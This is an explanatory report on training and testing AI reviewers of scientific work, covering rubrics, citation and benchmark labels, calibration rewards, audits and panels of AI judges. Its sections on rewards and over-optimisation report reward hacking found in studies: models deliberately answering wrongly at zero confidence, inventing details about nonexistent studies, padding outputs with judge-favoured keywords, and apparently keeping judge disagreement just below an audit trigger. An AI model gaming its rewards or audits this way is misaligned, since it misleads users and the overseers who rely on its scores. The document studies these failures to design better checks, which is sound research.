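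A rubric has to be specific to be useful. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, gives the example of a rubric that rewards asking for "additional experiments". This doesn't specify whether the paper needs a comparison with an existing method or a test of how robust its results are. *ActReview* therefore writes a separate rubric for each weakness of each paper, and adds hard rules against faults such as describing content that isn't in the paper.

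A rubric score of 0.7 means that a plan met 70% of the weighted criteria, but a plan with that score could have any chance of success. The score also hides disagreement about what matters, because the rubric's writer settles it before training begins. Turning scores into probabilities would require recording how often experts approve of plans with each score, and then rescaling the scores as Platt scaling does.

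### Training on citations

Citations supply far more labels than experts could. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfields and similar dates. In each pair, one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. They gave both titles and abstracts to a language model, Scientific Judge, which reasoned about them before predicting which paper had more citations.

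They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. In the tests, the model had to pick the right paper in both orders of presentation to be marked correct, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. The table shows the results for a model with 30 billion parameters.

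| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in all fields, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, a much more general model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test, about the same as the smaller model. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, with 87.5% to the smaller model's 83.5%. The smaller model's improvement is more interesting than this comparison. It also gained between 8 and 12 points on pairs linked to the same researcher and on pairs with closely matched topics, so its improvement can't all be due to recognising famous laboratories or popular subjects.

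Transfer to biology was less even. Tong and colleagues report on their project page that, on 160 pairs of biology papers, an earlier version of the 30-billion-parameter judge rose from 45.0% to 71.2%, but a 4-billion-parameter judge rose only from 56.9% to 57.5%.

These comparisons are easier than the ones an editor makes. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The ICLR test paired papers from the top tenth of review scores with papers from the bottom tenth, with a typical gap of about 6 points on a 10-point scale. That helps explain how the judge did so well on review scores even though Cortes and Lawrence found almost no link between scores and citations among accepted papers.

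Tong and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose follow-up research. Thinker wrote several ideas for each published paper. The judge compared every pair of them, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In 81.5% of cases, a panel of three language models preferred the trained Thinker's ideas to those of the untrained version. But the figure was already 73.0% when Thinker was trained with an untrained judge, so the judge's training on citations accounts for only part of the gain. The evaluation also relied entirely on language models, which may share the judge's preferences, and nobody carried out the ideas.

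Citations record what thousands of researchers chose to build on, and they exist for every field. The judge's success with review scores suggests it learned something broader than citation habits. But fashionable topics and early luck also raise citation counts, as they did downloads in the music experiment, and some important papers go unnoticed for years. Much of this remains even when papers are matched by subfield and date. In one published example, the judge considered the papers' dates, the breadth of their topics and their "citation momentum". This was sensible because it had been prompted to pick the paper with more citations, but a reader interested in quality might have asked something else.

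Citation labels can also damage calibration in the same way majority votes do. A lead of 1,000 citations to 10 gets the same label as a lead of 30 to 20, and the closest pairs never enter the data. The judge outputs only a choice, but even if it output probabilities that were right for the pairs in the data, they would probably be too confident for two similar papers.

### Training on benchmark results

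Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used benchmark scores, which depend less on fashion, as the label. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards for language-processing benchmarks, removed the results from the descriptions, and trained models to predict which idea had scored higher on a given benchmark.

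Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, improved from 20.1% to 77.1%, again counting only choices right in both orders. GPT-5 scored 61.1%. On 1,750 pairs another research group had assembled, a version trained to reason before answering scored 67.5%, while GPT-4.1 with a literature search scored 51.4%.

The advantage nearly disappeared outside language processing. On 705 pairs from areas such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. GPT-5's score also fell, so these pairs were probably harder, but the smaller lead suggests that much of what the trained models had learned was specific to language-processing benchmarks.

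A benchmark score is better evidence than a citation count that a method works, but it is a narrower measure. An idea can raise a score slightly without teaching anyone much, and a paper that opens up a new problem may have no existing benchmark to measure it. Neither dataset includes ideas that failed so badly that nobody published them.

Mule and colleagues sorted their test pairs by how far apart the scores were. The model with 77.1% accuracy overall was right on 71% of the closest pairs and about 85% of the others. A calibrated model would be less confident about the close pairs. This model could have learned that from its training, which minimised −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right label. Training this way on many similar pairs can teach a model calibrated probabilities, even with only a single result for each pair. But Mule and colleagues evaluated the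 models' choices, not their probabilities. Other versions were trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. That training did less to encourage calibration, because it rewarded only a correct choice and a correct format.

The reasoning also got worse in ways that accuracy didn't reveal. Two versions were still right more than 70% of the time. One stopped giving reasons before its answer, and when the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences. The other gave "more recent" as the reason an idea was better, although the descriptions contained no dates.

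### Rewarding honest probabilities

A reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one does not train a model to express doubt. Suppose paper A has a 70% chance of being cited more than paper B. Choosing A gives an average reward of 0.7 and choosing B gives 0.3, so training keeps making A more likely until the model chooses it almost every time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

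Subtracting the model's own probability from the reward corrects this. If the model gives A probability *p*, choosing A earns 0.7 − *p* on average, and choosing B earns 0.3 − (1 − *p*), which is *p* − 0.7. Choosing A therefore earns more than choosing B when *p* is below 0.7 and less when it is above, so training moves *p* towards 0.7. In expectation, this has the same effect as minimising the Brier score.

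*SanSi* (2026) tried this reward in three training runs. The average calibration error was modestly lower than with ordinary training on labelled examples (0.076 compared with 0.093), and accuracy was almost the same. *Narrow Decision Models* points out that reinforcement learning isn't necessary when the right answer is known for every option, because the developer can minimise a scoring rule directly. Experts' votes and citations provide answers of this kind. Reinforcement learning is more useful to a funding body, which sees only how the projects it funded turned out.

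Many models write out their reasoning, give an answer and then state their confidence as a percentage. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains such models with a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. If the stated confidence is *q*, a right answer receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one receives −*q*². A model whose answer has a 70% chance of being right averages 0.49 if it states 70%, 0.45 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%. When the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, the average reward is the square of that chance, so finding better answers also increases the reward. Raising the chance from 70% to 80% raises the average reward from 0.49 to 0.64.

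The correctness part is essential because the Brier penalty alone would reward deliberate mistakes. A model that honestly reported 70% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.21, while one that deliberately gave a wrong answer with 0% confidence would not be penalized. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking". They show that the combined reward is safe only if the Brier penalty is weighted no more heavily than correctness. If the penalty has twice the weight, a model with a 25% chance of being right averages −0.125 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate mistake.

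In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, learned to give an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time. Its calibration error was 0.00, but its accuracy was 0%. A model trained with a Brier penalty had a calibration error of 0.02 and an accuracy of 34.4%. Tan and colleagues found that models also chose wrong answers on practical question sets when the reward allowed it, but safe rewards were resistant to this.

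A model that must choose between two papers can't easily exploit this loophole, because it would need to know for certain which one is worse. But a model that writes its own criticisms could make one it knows is false and give it 0% confidence.

Tan and colleagues assume that each question has definite right answers. For judgements of taste, the developer has to choose which event counts as right, and the model will then learn calibrated probabilities for that event. Scientific Judge could be retrained with a scoring rule on the same papers, including the close pairs, but it would learn to give calibrated forecasts of citations. It would need training data on individual experts' votes to forecast what an expert would think.

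### When another model learns to please the judge

A judge that is calibrated on human papers can lose its calibration when another model is trained to get high scores from it. Suppose 80% of human papers that discuss their limitations in detail are good, compared with 40% of papers that don't. A judge that gives papers an 80% or 40% chance of being good on that basis is calibrated. But a model trained this way will soon discuss limitations in detail in every paper, whatever the paper's quality. The judge will then give every paper an 80% chance of being good, even if only half of them are.

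Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance as measured by a better one, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. This can happen even without further training, if a developer generates many answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the apparent improvement was real. They trained small Qwen and Llama models against small reward models from the same families, then checked the results with two stronger reward models. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward did not appear in the stronger models' scores. In one run, that share rose from 7% after 50 steps to 39% after 600. The stronger models' scores levelled off but didn't collapse,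 probably because the training penalised large departures from the original model.

The two reward models used as judges were equally accurate, at about 80% on unseen comparisons, but the models trained with them developed opposite faults. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist.

| Model being trained | Judge | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
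|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen judge favoured confident detail, and the Llama judge favoured a show of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Neither could check facts. A judge's accuracy on existing work therefore poorly predicts what another model will learn from it. The AI reviewers that marked down hedged papers would probably teach a writing model to stop admitting doubt.

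Rubrics fail in a similar way. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical questions, with a weak AI judge checking each criterion. Three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge newly marked as met early in training, and 65% of those at the end. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

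Training with a better judge didn't fix the rubric's flaws. When the three strong judges used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the model trained this way on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90% of the weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults or being correct. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, likewise found that some aspects of quality fell as the total rubric score rose.

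An author can exploit an AI reviewer without training a model. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that having a language model rewrite papers raised their scores from AI reviewers more often than it lowered them. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a system that was improving its own prompt identified keywords that the judge favored. It put them in a standard preamble to every explanation, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

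### Fresh labels, panels and abstention

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting expert labels on the trained model's latest outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model overvalued apologies, and the model in training apologised persistently until its training collapsed. Fresh labels could have taught the reward model that these apologies were worthless. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

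A small set of labels can give false reassurance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that developers tuned until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them 51.9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tested random audits, which replaced the judge's scores for some answers with scores from the stronger reward models and penalized answers the judge had greatly overrated. They varied how often the audits happened but kept the expected penalty constant. They also tried auditing only the answers that one judge scored much higher than another did. The table shows how often separate AI judges preferred the model's answers after this training to its answers before it.

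| Method | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 2% of answers, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 20% of answers, small fines | 71.4% |
| Audits where two judges disagreed | 73.1% |
| Lower of two judges' scores | 61.4% |
| Penalty for long answers | 60.4% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones, perhaps because a few large penalties made training erratic. Auditing answers on which judges disagreed worked best, although the share of answers audited rose from the planned 5% to 8.2% as the model changed. There was also weak evidence that the model had learned to keep disagreement just below the level that triggered an audit.

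In these experiments, each audit was a cheap call to another model. Each run produced about 307,000 answers. If people audited 20% of them and spent ten minutes on each, roughly the time TASTE's researchers spent on a proposal, the audits would take over 10,000 hours. A developer relying on human experts would have to run far fewer audits or train on fewer answers.

Panels of judges are cheaper, but they can make results worse. In the table, taking the lower of two judges' scores produced worse answers than using a single judge, and made them much longer. The two judges had learned from the same comparisons, so they may have shared some mistakes, which pooling can't cancel. Their disagreement was more useful for choosing what to audit than as part of the reward.

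Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the criteria during training so that a model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric before training starts. To decide when to stop training, Mahmoud and colleagues propose comparing the probability the model assigns to rubric-guided answers with and without access to the rubric. The difference was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the strong judges' scores, while the training judge's scores kept rising.

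A judge could also abstain when it is unsure. Tan and colleagues describe a quiz that rewards abstaining at the right times. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the confidence required to answer. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A judge that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. Averaging these quizzes over many thresholds produces a scoring rule, and one way of weighting the thresholds gives exactly the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

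Abstention is useful for close calls between ordinary papers, but it gives little protection against a model trained to produce papers the judge rates highly. In the example above, the judge gave such papers an 80% chance of being good when only half of them were, so it would never have abstained. The decision to abstain therefore needs evidence besides the judge's confidence, such as a second judge's disagreement or a sign that the paper is unlike those the judge was trained on.

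## How could anyone check that a reviewer's taste is calibrated?

A model that learns to give honest probabilities in training can still get them wrong on new papers, so someone has to test it. The six tests below work for both human and AI reviewers. A reviewer can do well on the first four and still be badly calibrated.

| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden duplicates and reworded copies | Verdicts depend on luck or wording | Whether the stable verdicts are right |
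| Pairs shown in both orders | Verdicts depend on position | Whether the reviewer picks the better work |
| Planted flaws of known severity | The reviewer misses faults or invents them | Whether it can judge importance or originality |
| A second, independent panel | Other qualified judges don't share its opinions | Whether the panel is wrong too |
| Stated probability against observed frequency | The reviewer is over- or underconfident | Whether it can separate good work from bad |
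| Later outcomes, fixed in advance | Its forecasts don't come true | Whether the outcome measures quality |

### An exam for wine judges

The California State Fair once used the first test as an entrance exam for its wine judges, but later dropped it. Pucilowski (2019), the fair's chief judge, explains in *Pooch Pucilowski Observations on Wine Judging* that the exam tested only whether judges were consistent, and doubts that anyone could test whether they were good.

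In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2014) proposed a test that requires a judge to give similar awards to identical wines. An examiner decides how many neighbouring awards, on a scale from No Award to Gold, count as similar, then calculates how likely a judge is to pass by luck. When Hodgson and Cao applied the test to judges at a major competition, few passed, and many who failed had long careers in the wine industry.

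A judge can look consistent by luck. If a judge picks at random among four awards (No Award, Bronze, Silver and Gold), three glasses of the same wine will get identical awards one time in 16, and awards no more than one step apart 34% of the time. The lenient threshold is therefore almost useless with one wine, but a random judge would meet it on four wines in a row only 1.4% of the time.

A judge who ignores the wine but prefers Silver is harder to catch. If 70% of his awards are Silver, 15% Bronze and 15% Gold, he meets the lenient threshold 89% of the time with one wine and 61% of the time with four. Many AI reviewers also favor the middle of the scale. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review submissions to ICLR 2027 on a four-point scale, and they gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. If scores one point apart counted as similar, nearly all of these models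 would pass. An examiner should therefore also check that a reviewer gives different papers different scores, as the CWS index does.

A reviewer that scores one kind of work reliably may not do so for another. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* tested whether tasters who scored three glasses of one wine reliably also scored other wines of the same grape reliably. The results largely supported this for Sauvignon Blanc but barely for Pinotage. An AI reviewer that scores theory papers consistently might likewise score experimental papers erratically.

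### Duplicates, swaps and planted flaws

Organisers can tell people about a test without spoiling it. In the study UC Davis summarises, the tasters knew someone was checking their consistency, but not which wines were duplicates. Papers are harder to disguise than wines because people remember them. An organiser's best option is probably to wait several months and then send the reviewer a reworded copy with a new title.

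Exact duplicates of a paper are easy to use with an AI reviewer, because it won't remember the first copy if each review starts in a fresh session. But a reviewer run at a temperature of 0 can easily pass that test. Reworded copies are a more informative test, provided someone checks that the rewording hasn't changed the claims or evidence. The confident and hedged versions of ICLR papers were a test of this kind.

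When a reviewer compares two papers, the chances it gives each of being better have to sum to 100%, even if it sees the papers in a different order each time. If it gives paper A a 70% chance when A comes first, it should give paper B 30% when B comes first. If it gives B 45%, the total is 115%, so at least one figure is wrong, whichever paper is better. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model that asserts both a factual claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them.

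Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine AI judges all favoured the answer labelled A, even though the prompt warned them against this. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias, but a judge with no taste that always picked the first paper would then average 50% for every pair and pass the test.

To test a reviewer with planted flaws, organisers add one flaw to each copy of a sound paper, after experts have agreed how serious each flaw is. A gap in a proof that breaks the main theorem should lower the score a lot, while a mislabelled axis should barely change it. The test also needs clean copies, because a reviewer can catch most flaws by complaining about everything. Guo had critiques by two versions of Claude Opus rewritten in a neutral format. The newer version's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, and the older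 version's listed 12. A longer list is more likely to include a planted flaw by luck.

If the reviewer also states the probability that each copy contains a serious flaw, the organisers can check its calibration immediately. But they chose how many copies to plant flaws in, so the figures would need correcting before anyone applied them to ordinary papers. The check also covers only flaws that someone knows how to plant.

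### How many judgements does a test need?

If a reviewer is right in a share *p* of *n* independent judgements, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For TASTE's 92 pairs and an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is 10 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Solving for *n* shows that checking a stated probability of 70% to within 5 points, at the same level of confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05², or about 320 judgements.

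| Stated probability | Judgements needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 384 |
| 60% | 369 |
| 70% | 323 |
| 80% | 246 |
| 90% | 138 |
| All five | 1,460 |

The table assumes that the reviewer is roughly calibrated, which is what the test is supposed to check. If verdicts given at 90% come true only half the time, that level also needs 384 judgements. To be safe, an examiner should plan for 384 judgements at each of the five levels, or about 1,900 in total.

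Reviewers also don't use every level equally often. A reviewer who gives 90% to only one paper in 20 would have to review 2,760 papers to produce 138 such verdicts. Even the 1,460 judgements in the table would take 73 years for a researcher who reviews 20 papers a year. Conferences can check whether their human reviewers are calibrated as a group, but they can hardly ever check one person. An AI reviewer could read that many papers in a day, so the limit is the number of papers with known outcomes.

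With too few judgements, even a perfectly calibrated reviewer can look badly calibrated. If TASTE's 92 pairs were spread over five levels of stated probability, each level would have about 18. At the 70% level, a perfectly calibrated reviewer's success rate would differ from 70% by about 9 percentage points on average through luck alone, so a plot of stated probability against observed frequency needs error bars. Comparing the reviewer's average stated probability with its overall success rate needs fewer judgements, under 400 in total. This can detect general overconfidence, but not errors that cancel out between levels.

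Ten judges reading 100 papers should count as 100 observations, not 1,000, because adding judges doesn't add papers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges compare pairs of answers. Counting every vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of comparisons where counting each pair once did not.

Errors in the labels distort the plot too. A reviewer that picked the better proposal 90% of the time would match the labels only about 80% of the time at TASTE's estimated agreement ceiling of 87%. If it stated 90% confidence, it would look overconfident even though that confidence was accurate.

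### Second panels and later outcomes

The fairest way to compare an AI reviewer with a human one is to score both against the same reference. Guo picked one human reviewer for each ICLR paper and used the average rating from the other two as the reference. Across 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's rankings correlated with the reference at 0.44, and the chosen reviewers' ratings correlated at 0.23. The 95% interval for the difference (−0.01 to 0.42) just includes zero, so 99 papers were too few to establish that the model did better. Human reviews are also a poor check if the reviewers wrote them using a model similar to the one being tested.

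Anyone testing a reviewer against later outcomes should specify the event, the date and the data source before anyone reviews the papers. Otherwise they can try different years and cutoffs until the reviewer looks good. "Highly cited" is too vague, because applied papers and benchmarks usually gather more citations than theoretical work of similar quality, as *ReviewGuard* (2026) points out. "In the top tenth by citations after two years, among papers from the same field and month" would be better.

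These tests can be small. *ReviewGuard* checked a system on 91 rejected papers, 20 of which later reached a set number of citations. The system's top nine choices included three of those 20, while nine random choices would include about two on average.

Guo has registered tests of AI reviewers on up to 1,000 ICLR 2027 submissions and will score them once the decisions come out on 16 December 2026. The models produced a probability of acceptance for each paper they reviewed, so the decisions could also show whether those probabilities are calibrated.

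A reviewer's ratings can be checked against acceptance decisions within weeks, but checking them against lasting influence takes years, and by then the model may have been replaced. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, the share rated favourably was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. On a separate set of 57 papers, the two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.73. Much of the ranking stayed the same, but an acceptance threshold fitted to the old version would be badly wrong for the new one. Testers have to repeat the checks for each version, which favours using outcomes that are known quickly.

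### Papers the model remembers

Testing a reviewer on old papers avoids the wait for outcomes, but a model may have learned those outcomes in training. Given only the titles of papers that ICLR had already decided on, Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27 of them and was right every time. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers it said it recognised, when Guo would have expected it to accept 5.

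Asking a model whether it recognises a paper is an unreliable safeguard, because Opus 4.6 also claimed to recognise papers that first appeared months after its release. It is safer to use only outcomes from after the model's training data ends.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, measured how much memory can distort a test of forecasts. Fifteen models gave probabilities for questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. Large commercial models appeared to beat small ones by 35.8%, but the gap was 8.9% on 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended. The newer questions may have differed in other ways, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Even so, anyone choosing a model by its results on the older questions would have greatly overestimated the benefit of a large one.

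Developers could also keep an old model with downloadable weights and test it on papers that were published after its training and whose outcomes are now known. This would test whether a training method can produce calibrated taste, but wouldn't show that the current model has it.

### Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

Some judgements, such as whether a question was worth asking, may never have an outcome to check. In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a way to reward honest answers to such questions, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Prelec's score for an answer is

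ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. People earn a separate score for accurate predictions. An answer therefore does well if it is more common than people expected, even if most people disagree with it.

The method works because people's own reactions are evidence of how others will react. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of paper, and 60% of reviewers find the first kind original, while 20% find the second kind original. A reviewer who finds a paper original thinks it is probably the first kind, and expects 50% of reviewers to agree. A reviewer who doesn't find it original expects only 33% of reviewers to find it original. If the paper really is the first kind, the geometric mean of the predictions is about 42.5%, so the answer "original" scores ln(0.60/0.425), or 0.34.

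| Answer | Score if 60% find the paper original | Score if 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| "Original" | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| "Not original" | −0.34 | 0.24 |

A reviewer who finds the paper original gives the first column a 75% chance, so she can expect an average of 0.11 for saying it is original and −0.19 for saying it isn't. A reviewer who doesn't find it original can expect an average of 0.05 for saying it isn't and −0.28 for saying it is. Both do better by telling the truth if the others do too.

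Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* points out that the organisers never need to learn the truth, which is an advantage over prediction markets. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* lists artistic judgements, chess and medical diagnoses among its uses. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) says the reward for honesty shrinks when everyone already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. Reviewers often reject the same paper for different reasons.

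Peer prediction is a broader family of methods that score a report by how well it predicts other people's reports. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of model B's answer before and after seeing model A's answer. Model A's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first.

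Suppose the expert gives a 20% chance that reviewer 2 will report an error in a proof, and raises this to 60% after reading reviewer 1's report. If reviewer 2 does report the error, reviewer 1 scores ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If not, reviewer 1 scores ln(0.4/0.8), or −0.69. If 60% is the correct probability, reviewer 1 scores 0.38 on average, while a vague report that left the estimate at 20% would score 0.

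The expert can be much weaker than the models it scores. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 135 million parameters to produce the reward for training one with 8 billion. This training restored most of the truthfulness that the larger model had lost when the researchers trained it to deceive. Their basic proof assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs, although a large and varied group can approximately make up for differences in those beliefs.

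### The objection that peers reward shared error

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that these methods can reward people "for coordination, not for accuracy". For example, students grading each other's essays could all base their grades on length, which they can see at a glance. Each student's grades would then predict the others' very well, and a student who read the essays carefully would score worse as a grader.

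They prove that when such shortcuts exist, no method that uses only the graders' own reports, without knowing in advance how those reports are distributed, can guarantee that honest, careful grading gives everyone the highest reward. They prefer spot checks, in which a trusted expert grades a few of the same essays and the student's reward depends on agreeing with the expert. Adding the peer-prediction methods they examined to the spot checks required the expert to grade more essays. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) measures peer prediction by how many spot checks it is worth, and finds that it is worth few when the peers make little effort, because their reports are mostly noise.

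AI reviewers could share a shortcut without intending to. If two models both learned to prefer long papers, each model's honest reports would help predict the other's. Peer prediction would reward them both, whether or not their opinions were right, because it tests only whether reports are honest and informative about other reports.

### Why ten AI judges are worth about three

The effect of shared mistakes can be measured on questions with known answers. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, their combined votes carry about as much information as

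*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. This uses the same arithmetic as the Spearman-Brown formula, but here the judges share errors instead of a valid opinion. As the panel grows, its value approaches a limit of 1/*r*.

| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
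| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

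Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. The comparison is biased in people's favor because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so mistakes that most people share don't count.

Averaging more runs of one model adds even less, because the runs would mostly repeat the same opinion. Guo found that two runs of the same Opus version ranked papers almost identically, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 for the two versions tested. Using different models helps more. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between different models identified correct solutions to reasoning problems better than repeated answers from one model did. But models from different companies can still make the same errors. The three frontier models in the table did so 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated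 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

AI panels are also a poor substitute for people for measuring how divided a field is. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the votes of 32 models with the spread of human opinion on three sets of language questions. The models' votes were about as close to that spread as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people. The researchers extrapolated that adding more models of the same kind would never bring the panel closer than about four people would.

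Statistical methods that estimate judges' accuracy from their agreement alone usually assume independent errors, so they fail when the judges share mistakes. Hossain and colleagues instead recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. One of their experiments used 100 human-labelled examples. By the formula above, this gives a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points on a judge's accuracy. That many examples can reveal a large blind spot, but they are far too few to check five levels of confidence.
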